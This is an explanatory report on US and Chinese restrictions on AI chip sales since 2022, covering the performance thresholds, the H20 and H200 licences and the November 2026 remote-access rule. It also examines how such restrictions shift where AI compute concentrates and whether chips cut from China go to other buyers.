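# Chip sales restrictions and where AI development concentrates

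## What is a chip sales restriction, and what is in dispute?

A chip sales restriction is a government's limit on who may buy the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The leading example is the set of US export controls on sales to China, which have covered advanced AI chips broadly since October 2022. Such restrictions appeal to governments because developers of the most capable AI systems need very large numbers of these chips, and only a few companies can make them. Their effect on AI development is in dispute. A restriction may push the developers it shuts out to use other hardware and limit how much computing they do, or it may mainly protect the lead of the developers who can still buy the chips.

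### What the chips do, and why developers keep buying them

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplications and additions that can run at the same time. Nvidia, the American company with the largest share of the market, sells graphics processors (GPUs), which descend from chips that draw images on a screen. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon designs Trainium. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the release price of Nvidia's H100 in 2022 at $34,000. That was six times the price of Nvidia's 2016 chip, the P100, but the H100 did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Analysts measure a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same rated processing power.

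In AI, compute means the amount of calculation a developer has available or uses. Much of it goes into training. In the first stage, pretraining, chips process a huge amount of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. In post-training, developers then use more compute to make the model better at particular tasks, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to math problems. Running the finished model, which developers call inference, also takes compute every time someone uses it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, use more the longer they work. Researchers also need chips for the experiments they use to work out how to build the next model.

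Scaling means improving AI systems by spending more compute on training or running them. Developers do it because performance improves by a fairly predictable amount when they raise training compute, an empirical pattern known as scaling laws. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, Egan (2025) estimated that training compute for notable models doubles roughly every five and a half months. Her example of the largest training run to that date was Grok 4, which xAI trained on a cluster of 200,000 Nvidia GPUs. Scaling laws also help explain the US controls. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* cites Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, who traces the 2022 rules to a conclusion in the National Security Council that advanced chips would drive progress in AI.

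Developers can improve their models with better algorithms as well as with more chips. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. It has risen quickly, and Egan uses an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of fixed capability halves about every eight months. Poorer developers can therefore eventually afford a level of performance that only the richest can afford this year, but the next level up still requires more compute than anyone has yet used. The capability lag is the time between a leading developer reaching a level of performance and a follower reaching it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, which performs about as well. Such a short lag is hard to interpret because a follower can learn from the leader. For example, it can train its own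 model on the outputs of the leader's model, which is called distillation, and so use much less compute than the leader did.

### From a design to a data centre

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design AI chips, the first step in the supply chain, and most of them leave manufacturing to other companies. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly every leading chip, forming the circuits on silicon discs called wafers. It depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines.

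This kind of processor is of little use without fast memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's supply, and China makes only small quantities. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that HBM had grown to about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips by the end of 2025. The last step in making the chip is advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory. TSMC also does this step, placing the two side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them.

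Server builders then mount the finished chips in racks, and an operator installs the racks in a data centre with the power and cooling to run them. Some developers own their data centres, while others rent capacity from a cloud company and may never own a chip.

Only a few firms carry out each of the early steps in chip production, so a government that wants to control the flow of chips has few firms to regulate. It can forbid Nvidia to sell a finished chip to a certain buyer. It can also limit sales of HBM or lithography machines, which makes it harder for the excluded country to produce its own chips. A government's reach depends on where the firms are. Most chip designers are subject to US law, but the United States needs the Netherlands' cooperation to restrict ASML's sales of lithography machines. More firms are involved after a chip leaves the factory, and keeping track of them takes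 more work.

The narrow supply chain also affects how much a developer diversifies its hardware by switching chip designers. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* shows that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all depend on the same three components: advanced logic wafers, HBM and TSMC's packaging. A developer that replaces Nvidia's chips with Google's therefore keeps most of the same supply chain. Huawei's Ascend chips differ more, because US controls cut Huawei off from TSMC and the company now relies on a separate manufacturing chain. For a Chinese buyer under the US rules, access to a separate chain matters more than a choice between US designers, because the rules define restricted chips by performance and apply equally to AMD and Nvidia.

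Data and algorithms can't be controlled in the same way as compute, because anyone who has them can copy them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three properties that distinguish compute. It is detectable because large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, excludable because a seller can refuse a buyer, and quantifiable because one can count operations. The third property is the weakest for controlling capability, because algorithmic efficiency rapidly changes what a given number of operations can achieve.

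### Selling and using, abroad and at home

A sales restriction applies when a chip changes hands or crosses a border, while a use restriction governs who runs programs on the chip afterwards and for what purpose. A chip can easily be sold legally and then used in a prohibited way. Ansari points out that export controls depend on someone being able to check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale and to detect its diversion through a third country, but the controls do not provide the means to do either.

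The most common gap is remote access, which means using chips in another country's data centre over a network, without importing them. Until November 2026, US rules mainly controlled where the hardware went. That month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, issued a rule meant to stop developers from using data centres in third countries to get round the shipment limits (BIS, 2026). According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can apply to chips that a foreign data centre has already installed, if the centre later begins to rent a large amount of computing to Chinese companies. The rule therefore partly restricts use, although it works through export law. Some proposals go further and would build the limit into the chip, for example with a counter that stops the processor after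 a set number of operations. Ansari considers such metering plausible but still in need of research and development.

Leakage is restricted compute that still reaches the restricted country's developers, through smuggling or rental abroad. Smuggling a chip and renting one with the seller's full knowledge both weaken the restriction's effect on compute, even if only smuggling breaks the law.

Chip sales restrictions also differ in whom they target. A restriction abroad limits sales of AI chips to buyers in another country. A restriction at home limits sales to developers in the government's own country, or the installation of chips for them. Ordinary AI regulation does neither. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but it does not limit how many chips a European developer may buy. Nearly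 all the evidence on sales restrictions concerns restrictions abroad, and it needs adjustment before it is applied to restrictions at home, because a restriction abroad leaves more of a scarce supply for the developers of the country that imposes it, whereas a restriction at home takes supply away from them.

### Three meanings of "where AI development concentrates"

"Where AI development concentrates" can refer to where the chips are, which companies own or rent them, or which developers make the leading models and in which countries they work. Researchers measure these separately. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, for instance, lists one body of work that uses customs records to track chips across borders and another that estimates how much of the world's compute the largest technology companies own.

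The country where chips are located may not be the home of the company that uses them. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* relays a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report about a planned cluster of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, worth around $2.5 billion. Aolani Cloud, which has a holding structure in the Cayman Islands, would own and operate the chips, and ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, would use them for research and development. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* adds Aolani's statement that its customers neither own the chips nor have any claim over them. A count of chips by location would credit this cluster to Malaysia and a count by owner would credit it to Aolani, but any model developed on it would be ByteDance's.

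Even calling a model Chinese requires a judgement, because ByteDance has sizable AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. A model that those teams developed on Malaysian chips would be Chinese mainly because ByteDance has its headquarters in China. The November 2026 rule classifies companies by the location of their headquarters or their ultimate parent's. Under that rule, a data centre that already gives Chinese companies large-scale access to chips has 90 days to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. The Malaysian plan dates from when US rules let Chinese companies rent chips that they could not import.

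### The two positions

The first position is that a restriction leads to more varied hardware and less scaling. It has no single founding text, and the arguments for it are spread across forum posts and policy papers. Developers who cannot get the leading chips have a reason to buy others, which gives the makers of those chips the market they lacked. Reports such as Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) describe this kind of move. Egan supports export controls but worries that relying on them too much may encourage supply chains that the United States does not control. On this view, a restriction also reduces scaling because a developer with less compute cannot train or run models on the same scale, so it puts more of its effort into efficiency. *Archimedes's Shortform* (2025), written under a pseudonym on the forum LessWrong,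 makes this argument. Some forum writers welcome the prospect because they want AI to advance more slowly, and they expect compute to contribute less to that advance when it is held by developers who do not want to race.

The second position is that a restriction preserves a lead and keeps rivals under pressure. Egan argues that more compute allows better models, wider deployment and more experiments, and that the results of all three go into the next generation of models, so an early advantage tends to grow. If technical trends hold and the controls become more effective, she expects the gap in capability between the United States and China to widen. She cites DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Scarcity puts pressure on a rival by forcing it to choose whether to use its chips to train a new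 model, serve customers or run experiments. Some people in forum debates hold a variant of this position, in which the restriction is useful as leverage because a government could offer to relax it in return for an agreement to slow down. Egan does not think restriction is enough, and recommends stricter enforcement together with more sales to partner countries.

### The steps that both positions rely on

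Both positions depend on the same chain of cause and effect, and the argument can fail at any step. A restriction reduces chip sales, which leaves the restricted country's developers with less compute. The shortage changes which hardware they use and how far they scale, and therefore what their models can do. Governments and developers on both sides then respond to the new balance of capability.

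Compute may fall by less than sales do, because of leakage or because domestic factories make up part of the loss. The first position in particular then faces a difficulty, because its two predictions, more varied hardware and less scaling, are in tension. Good and plentiful alternative chips would make hardware more varied but give developers no need to scale less, while poor or scarce ones would reduce scaling but add little variety. Both predictions can hold only if the substitutes are good enough to buy but too few or too weak to make up for the remaining loss of compute.

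Archimedes and Ryan Greenblatt discussed how compute affects AI capability in the comments on Archimedes's post. Archimedes suggested that the controls might speed up AI progress worldwide, since Chinese laboratories publish their efficiency gains and American ones can apply them with far more compute. Greenblatt replied that compute for experiments is one of the main drivers of algorithmic progress, perhaps the main one, so a laboratory short of chips should also discover fewer efficiencies. He thought it plausible that well-enforced controls would cut Chinese AI companies' compute by a factor of three. Archimedes agreed that the controls slow China down and that Greenblatt was probably right about the net effect, but saw no way to quantify the trade-off. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that the US had designed its controls to hold back large training runs, and that they did far less to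 limit inference, which was becoming more important to progress.

How rivals will respond is the least certain part. A government that sees its developers fall behind might invest heavily in domestic chips, settle for being a low-cost, fast follower, or seek an agreement. The country in front might use its lead to proceed more cautiously, or try to extend it. The second position depends on the lead lasting and being worth having. For the first position to mean that the whole field slows, and not only China, the leader must also slow down when its rival scales less.

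## What has been restricted since 2022, and what is in force now?

The US government has repeatedly tightened its controls on AI chips since October 2022, but has also loosened them several times since 2025. At the end of November 2026, US rules kept Nvidia's strongest chips out of China, allowed somewhat older ones under licence, and limited how much computing power data centres in other countries could rent to Chinese companies. China also restricted purchases of Nvidia's chips.

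### Total processing performance and the rules of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. It says they were meant to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". Under the original chip rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached both a limit on processing power and a limit on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia therefore made the H800 for Chinese customers. It calculated as fast as the H100 but exchanged data more slowly, which made it legal to sell.

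The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), again citing concern about China's military modernisation. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the new rule replaced the limit on data exchange with one on performance density, which is processing power divided by chip area. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, because chips were reaching China through intermediaries.

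The rules measure a chip's processing power as total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it does twice as many operations, but each counts for half as much, so a designer can't lower the chip's TPP by quoting its speed in a different number format.

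The 2023 rule covers every data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 if their performance density is at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density is at least 3.2. The rule does not cover Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20. The H20 does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400. Its silicon area is 814 square millimetres, the same as the H100's, so its performance density is about 2.9, which is below the 3.2 threshold for chips in its TPP range.

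The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, but its memory is faster. This matters for inference, because a model that is writing a long answer often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating. TPP does not capture memory speed at all. The makers' data sheets give these figures for the main chips in the dispute:

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory speed (GB per second) | Sale to China |
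|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Restricted since 2022 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Legal until autumn 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Legal until April 2025, then under licence |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Restricted |

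### Memory, country quotas and the H20

The December 2024 rules targeted chips that China makes for itself. Their stated purpose, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024), was to further impair China's capability to produce advanced semiconductors for weapons and AI. BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive US goods. It also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) notes that the rules extended US jurisdiction to more products made outside the United States. This mattered for HBM because two of its three main makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean.

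In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to every country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes its tiers. Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, could receive chips without individual licences. Most other countries could expect approval up to a national cap, and BIS would presume denial for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Purchases of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s, were exempt.

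The Diffusion Rule also limited where large cloud companies could put their chips. It was a more direct attempt to decide where AI computing takes place than any other US rule. A company with the broadest authorisation had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and the allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. For example, a company with the equivalent of one million H100s could have placed up to 70,000 in India.

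In May 2025, before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The older controls on China stayed in place, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). BIS also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating US export rules, and that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies could be a sign of a prohibited use. These warnings concerned existing law and did not create a general ban on renting computing power.

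The administration's policy on the H20 changed even faster. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to ship the chip to China, because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on inventory and purchase commitments. In July the company said that the government had promised to grant licences. The ban had lasted about three months, less time than it takes to plan and build a large data centre. In August Trump confirmed an arrangement under which Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

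### China's own restrictions

By the time Washington eased its restrictions, Beijing was discouraging purchases of the H20. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025 over alleged security weaknesses in the chip, which Nvidia denied. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had adapted to the US limits. Reports in November 2025 described official guidance that new state-funded data centres must use Chinese AI chips and that early-stage projects must remove foreign ones. Beijing did not publish these instructions, so press reports are the main evidence for them.

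China wants to reduce its dependence on US technology so that it is less exposed to future US restrictions. But its companies need more computing power than domestic suppliers can provide, so a complete ban on US chips would hurt them. China has therefore allowed some purchases and blocked others. A Chinese company that wants an Nvidia chip may need approval from both the US and Chinese governments, and either can reverse its decision.

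### The H200 licences

In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security carried out the decision the next month in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits narrowly include AMD's MI325X and exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

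The stated aim had also changed. Earlier rules aimed to deny China the means to modernise its military, while this one had conditions meant to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding US capabilities or supply. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for the sales on similar grounds, saying that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors.

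Under the rule, the total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau may be no more than half of the total shipped to US customers since the product's US launch. If US customers had received one million H200s, for instance, Nvidia could apply to export up to 500,000. A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, would have no US sales and therefore no allowance under this rule. The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay US orders or take factory capacity away from chips for US users.

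The applicant must also describe the buyer's security, list certain remote users and explain how the buyer will keep military users out. If the buyer rents out computing power, it needs BIS's agreement to pass on a model's trained weights (the numbers that make it work) to users not disclosed in the application. An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and must do so on US territory.

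Many accounts list a 25% payment among the conditions, but it does not appear in the text of the January rule. Outlook India's *Nvidia Stops H200 Chip Shipments to China After Jensen Huang's Exit* describes it as a tariff the government collects when the chips pass through the United States on their way to China. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they must enter the United States for testing, and the tariff applies there. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government charged an import tariff instead of repeating the H20 arrangement.

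The relaxation was also limited to shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies that wanted to install the same chips in other countries. On paper, ByteDance had a better chance of a licence to install its own H200s in Beijing than in Malaysia, although it could still rent someone else's chips in Malaysia.

Washington approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, according to a Reuters story carried by Republic World (*Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). Beijing then withheld approval for large-scale imports. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to enter mainland China. Beijing had evidently let smaller batches through, since several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each in the preceding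 months.

These batches probably account for much of the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to 25 October. The Hopper generation includes the H100, H20 and H200, and Nvidia did not say how much revenue came from each. At the H100's release price of $34,000, $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000 chips, which is consistent with seven buyers taking 10,000 each. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would cost more than $20 billion at that price, so most of them cannot be part of that quarter's sales.

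### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released the remote access rule introduced in the previous section, and it took effect three days later. Before then, as The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains, advanced chips needed a licence if they went to about 40 countries or to a company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. But BIS had advised that renting out computing power was outside the export rules, because the provider shipped nothing to the user.

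The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or the other countries under a US arms embargo. National Law Review gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, whether the computing comes from one data centre or several linked ones. This equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 B200s. ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster of 36,000 B200s would be roughly a hundred times the threshold.

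Private companies must do much of the work of enforcing the rule. Chip exporters and data centres must find out who owns their customers, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that they must look beyond the direct customer to companies that train models on a Chinese company's behalf. If a data centre refuses to provide the information, the supplier must presume the use is prohibited. The 90-day deadline for data centres that already serve Chinese companies is 17 February 2027. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed, so ByteDance can continue to rent chips abroad for that part of its business.

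BIS also now requires a licence for every advanced chip shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Recipient companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but must report on their shipments. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor, but it still needs a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

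BIS also tightened the requirements for chip factories. They must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they have grounds to conclude otherwise, and the rule gives them fewer ways to overcome that presumption when they do not know the designer well. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this affects designers in some friendly countries, including Israel. The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which had been published almost two years earlier.

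The legal basis for the data-centre requirement is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority. The agency's announcement says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. Enforcement is just as uncertain. In Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, Chris Miller said the rule would bring a large shift if there was "at least half-hearted enforcement".

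A day after the rule's release, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that she did not give a reason. Beijing's import limits may explain the halt. So may political pressure in Washington, since Huang had resigned the week before over an affair with a woman whom the US government was investigating for possible links to Chinese espionage and chip smuggling. The January rule remained in force, so the halt was Nvidia's decision, and it could resume shipments without a new rule.

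Huang had returned to Nvidia by late November with Trump's help, according to Mint. His return makes it more plausible that sales will resume, but it does not remove Beijing's limits. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts think the new chip curbs could test the fragile détente between the United States and China. China's Commerce Ministry has already threatened countermeasures against the November rule. According to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, China could retaliate through its exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, because its suspension of a ban on selling these minerals to the United States was about to expire.

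### Bills before Congress

The administration made all of these changes through rules, licences or private notices to companies, so a later decision can undo them the same way. Several bills would write parts of the policy into law. Accounts of their progress often describe a bill as enacted when only a committee or one chamber has approved it. A bill normally becomes law only after both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

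The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over the rental of controlled chips, which would make the November rule easier to defend in court. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but on 18 November WilmerHale still described it as proposed. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026, an early step in the legislative process.

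The other three bills address different gaps and are also best treated as proposals. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location, making diversion easier to detect. The SAFE Chips Act would stop the Commerce Department from licensing stronger chips for China for 30 months, preventing a president from repeating the H200 decision with Blackwell. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US controls on chipmaking machines.

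Any of the five bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lawmakers can also attach a bill's text to a larger law, such as the annual defence act, so one that fails on its own may still take effect.

### Measuring the effect of a changing policy

A simple comparison of China before and after October 2022 can't show what the restrictions have done, because the later period includes a year in which Chinese companies could legally buy the H800, a longer period in which they could buy the H20, and several months of H200 deliveries. The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for almost two years but was not enforced. A study that treated it as an active restriction would find little effect, but that result would not show what the rule's quotas would have done if enforced.

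The policy has also changed faster than AI development can respond to it. Chips work for years after delivery, so a ban on new sales only gradually reduces a country's total compute below what it would have been. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s and released it in December 2024, more than a year after the United States had stopped the sale of those chips. Buyers who expect a ban may also order early, so that purchases rise just before the rule takes effect and fall sharply afterwards. This makes the immediate effect look larger than the lasting one.

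Nvidia's sales figures do not show which government caused a change, so comparing its revenue from China with US rules alone would attribute the effects of some Chinese decisions to the US. H20 sales fell in the spring of 2025 after a US decision, but Beijing's discouragement helped keep them low after Washington relented. The halt of November 2026 has no confirmed cause.

A Chinese developer that can legally buy H200s this month does not know whether it can buy more next year, so it still has a reason to adapt its software to domestic chips. If many developers do this, comparing restricted and unrestricted periods will understate how much the policy as a whole has changed their choice of hardware.

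The rental rule may be easier to study because it has a numerical threshold and a fixed deadline in February 2027. But Nvidia stopped its Hopper shipments almost as soon as BIS released the rule, so a fall in Chinese companies' compute in 2027 could come from either change. To tell the two effects apart, researchers would need separate data on rented and imported chips.

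## When sales to one country are cut, where do the chips end up?

When Nvidia cannot sell a chip in China, it may sell the chip elsewhere, keep it in a warehouse, or never order it from the factory. The chip may also reach China anyway. A restriction increases the compute of the country that imposes it only if that country's developers receive chips they would otherwise have gone without.

### A worked example

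Suppose factories produce 100 identical AI chips a year. Country A buys 70 of them, country B buys 20 and country C buys 10. A's government then bars sales to B. If the factories still produce 100 chips, and A and C divide B's 20 in proportion to what they were already buying, A ends up with 87.5 chips and C with 12.5. If the factories cut output to 80 because nobody else wants the other 20 at the going price, A still gets 70 and C still gets 10.

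A has 87.5% of the chips in both cases, but its compute grows by a quarter in the first and not at all in the second. National shares therefore can't show whether a restriction gave A's developers more compute or only weakened their rival.

Suppose that output stays at 100 but 5 chips leak to B. A and C share the remaining 95, so A gets about 83.1 and C about 11.9. The leak is small compared with A's total, but it restores a quarter of what B lost. A still has almost 17 times as many chips as B, compared with 3.5 times before the ban.

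| Case | A | B | C | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the restriction | 70 | 20 | 10 | 70% |
| Output stays at 100 | 87.5 | 0 | 12.5 | 87.5% |
| Output falls to 80 | 70 | 0 | 10 | 87.5% |
| Output stays at 100, 5 chips leak | 83.1 | 5 | 11.9 | 83.1% |

The example is simplified. Real buyers don't divide spare chips in proportion to past purchases. If A's companies have the most money and the longest waiting lists, they may take all 20. Real chips also differ in power, so a manufacturer that stops making one model for B can use the same materials to make a better one for A.

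### Do sales to China take chips from American buyers?

The January 2026 rule on the H200 does not explain how to check exporters' assurances that sales to China will not reduce American supply. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed a method. Its *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) reaches different conclusions for chips that Nvidia had already made and chips that it would still have to make. The study considers extra sales to China, but the same reasoning applies in reverse when a government cuts sales.

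For chips already in stock, IFP found only weak evidence that a sale to China would hurt American buyers. Quarterly sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025. However, the hourly rent for an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 during 2025, so people still wanted to use the chip.

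Chinese buyers could reportedly get the H200 for about $27,000, while online prices in the United States were $30,000 to $34,000. Some American companies might have bought at the lower price, and IFP counts a sale as a diversion if even one of them would have. This is a strict test for sales to China, and one such buyer is poor evidence about the rest of the 700,000 chips.

For new production, IFP found strong evidence that making H200s for China would take capacity from American customers. It argued that the H200 needs the same scarce inputs as the chips American companies want, that suppliers of those inputs had sold out, and that American companies would have bought whatever the suppliers could make instead. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for the company's 3-nanometre wafers was three times what it could produce. All three main makers of HBM had sold their output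 through 2026.

How soon the loss would affect American buyers depends on how similar the chips are. The H200 and the B200 use the same type of HBM stack, so Nvidia can move stacks from one to the other without any change by its suppliers. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, uses a different type of memory, but SK Hynix and Micron make it with much of the same equipment as the older type. Memory makers plan their output well in advance, so a short run of H200s would delay Rubin less than steady production would.

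IFP also estimated the trade-off in computing power. An H200 has six HBM stacks and a B200 has eight, so the memory in 100,000 H200s is enough for 75,000 B200s. Since a B200 has about 2.3 times the H200's TPP, those 75,000 chips would have about 1.7 times the computing power of the 100,000 H200s. In the worked example, if B had been buying 20 H200s, the ban would free enough memory for 15 B200s. These have the computing power of about 34 H200s, so A and C would gain more compute than B lost.

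The 1.7 figure is a maximum, as IFP acknowledges, because it assumes that memory supply cannot grow. It also assumes that memory is the scarcest input. A B200 contains two large pieces of processor silicon and an H200 only one, so if TSMC's wafers were the bottleneck, giving up 100,000 H200s would free enough wafers for only about 50,000 B200s, which would have about 1.1 times the computing power of the H200s.

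A production pause in early 2026 gave some direct evidence of reallocation. Nvidia had made roughly 250,000 more H200s for China when it stopped production in March to wait for import approval from Beijing. It reportedly moved the capacity to Vera Rubin chips, which were in strong demand in the US. A few weeks later, Jensen Huang said that H200 production was restarting. Beijing caused this pause, but a US ban would also leave Nvidia to decide how to use the capacity.

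The GAIN AI Act, a bill Congress considered in 2025, rested on similar reasoning. It would have required chipmakers to give American buyers priority before exporting advanced chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Its premise was that American companies were waiting for chips and that a sale to China would make them wait longer. Brookings has objected to this premise. It may not hold over longer periods, because supply can respond to demand. A chip designer that expects large Chinese orders can reserve more factory capacity, and the revenue can help pay for its next design.

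Chip output has certainly grown. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. But this doesn't show that more Chinese orders would have made output grow faster. Memory makers already had more orders than they could fill, and SK Hynix and Micron did not expect their new HBM factories to reach mass production before 2027. For at least a year or two, the case in which output stays fixed seems closer to the real market.

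Finished chips are harder to redirect. When the US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia was left with chips it had designed for China and could no longer sell there. The H200 should be easier to sell elsewhere, but the H200s stored in Hong Kong won't add to anyone's compute until Beijing lets them in or Nvidia finds other buyers. Making them has probably already delayed some chips for American customers.

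Nvidia's sales in China have fallen, with no sign that the world market is shrinking. The market research firm IDC estimates that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44% (roughly 530,000) fewer than a year earlier (Baptista and Pan, *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*). IDC did not specify the models, so the figures don't show how much manufacturing capacity became available for other customers.

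### Where the compute is and who owns it

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, leaving about 18% for the rest of the world. Epoch combines customs records with data on domestic production. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), Epoch can track advanced AI chips from Taiwan because companies package nearly all of them there.

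China's share is larger when measured by number of chips than by computing power. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that describes Epoch's data, gives China 18% of the chips and less than 10% of the computing power. The average chip in China was therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

According to the newsletter, the United States received 60% to 63% of new compute each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The US share for the whole period, 72%, is much closer to the recent shares than to the early ones because supply grew so fast that most of the compute arrived after 2024.

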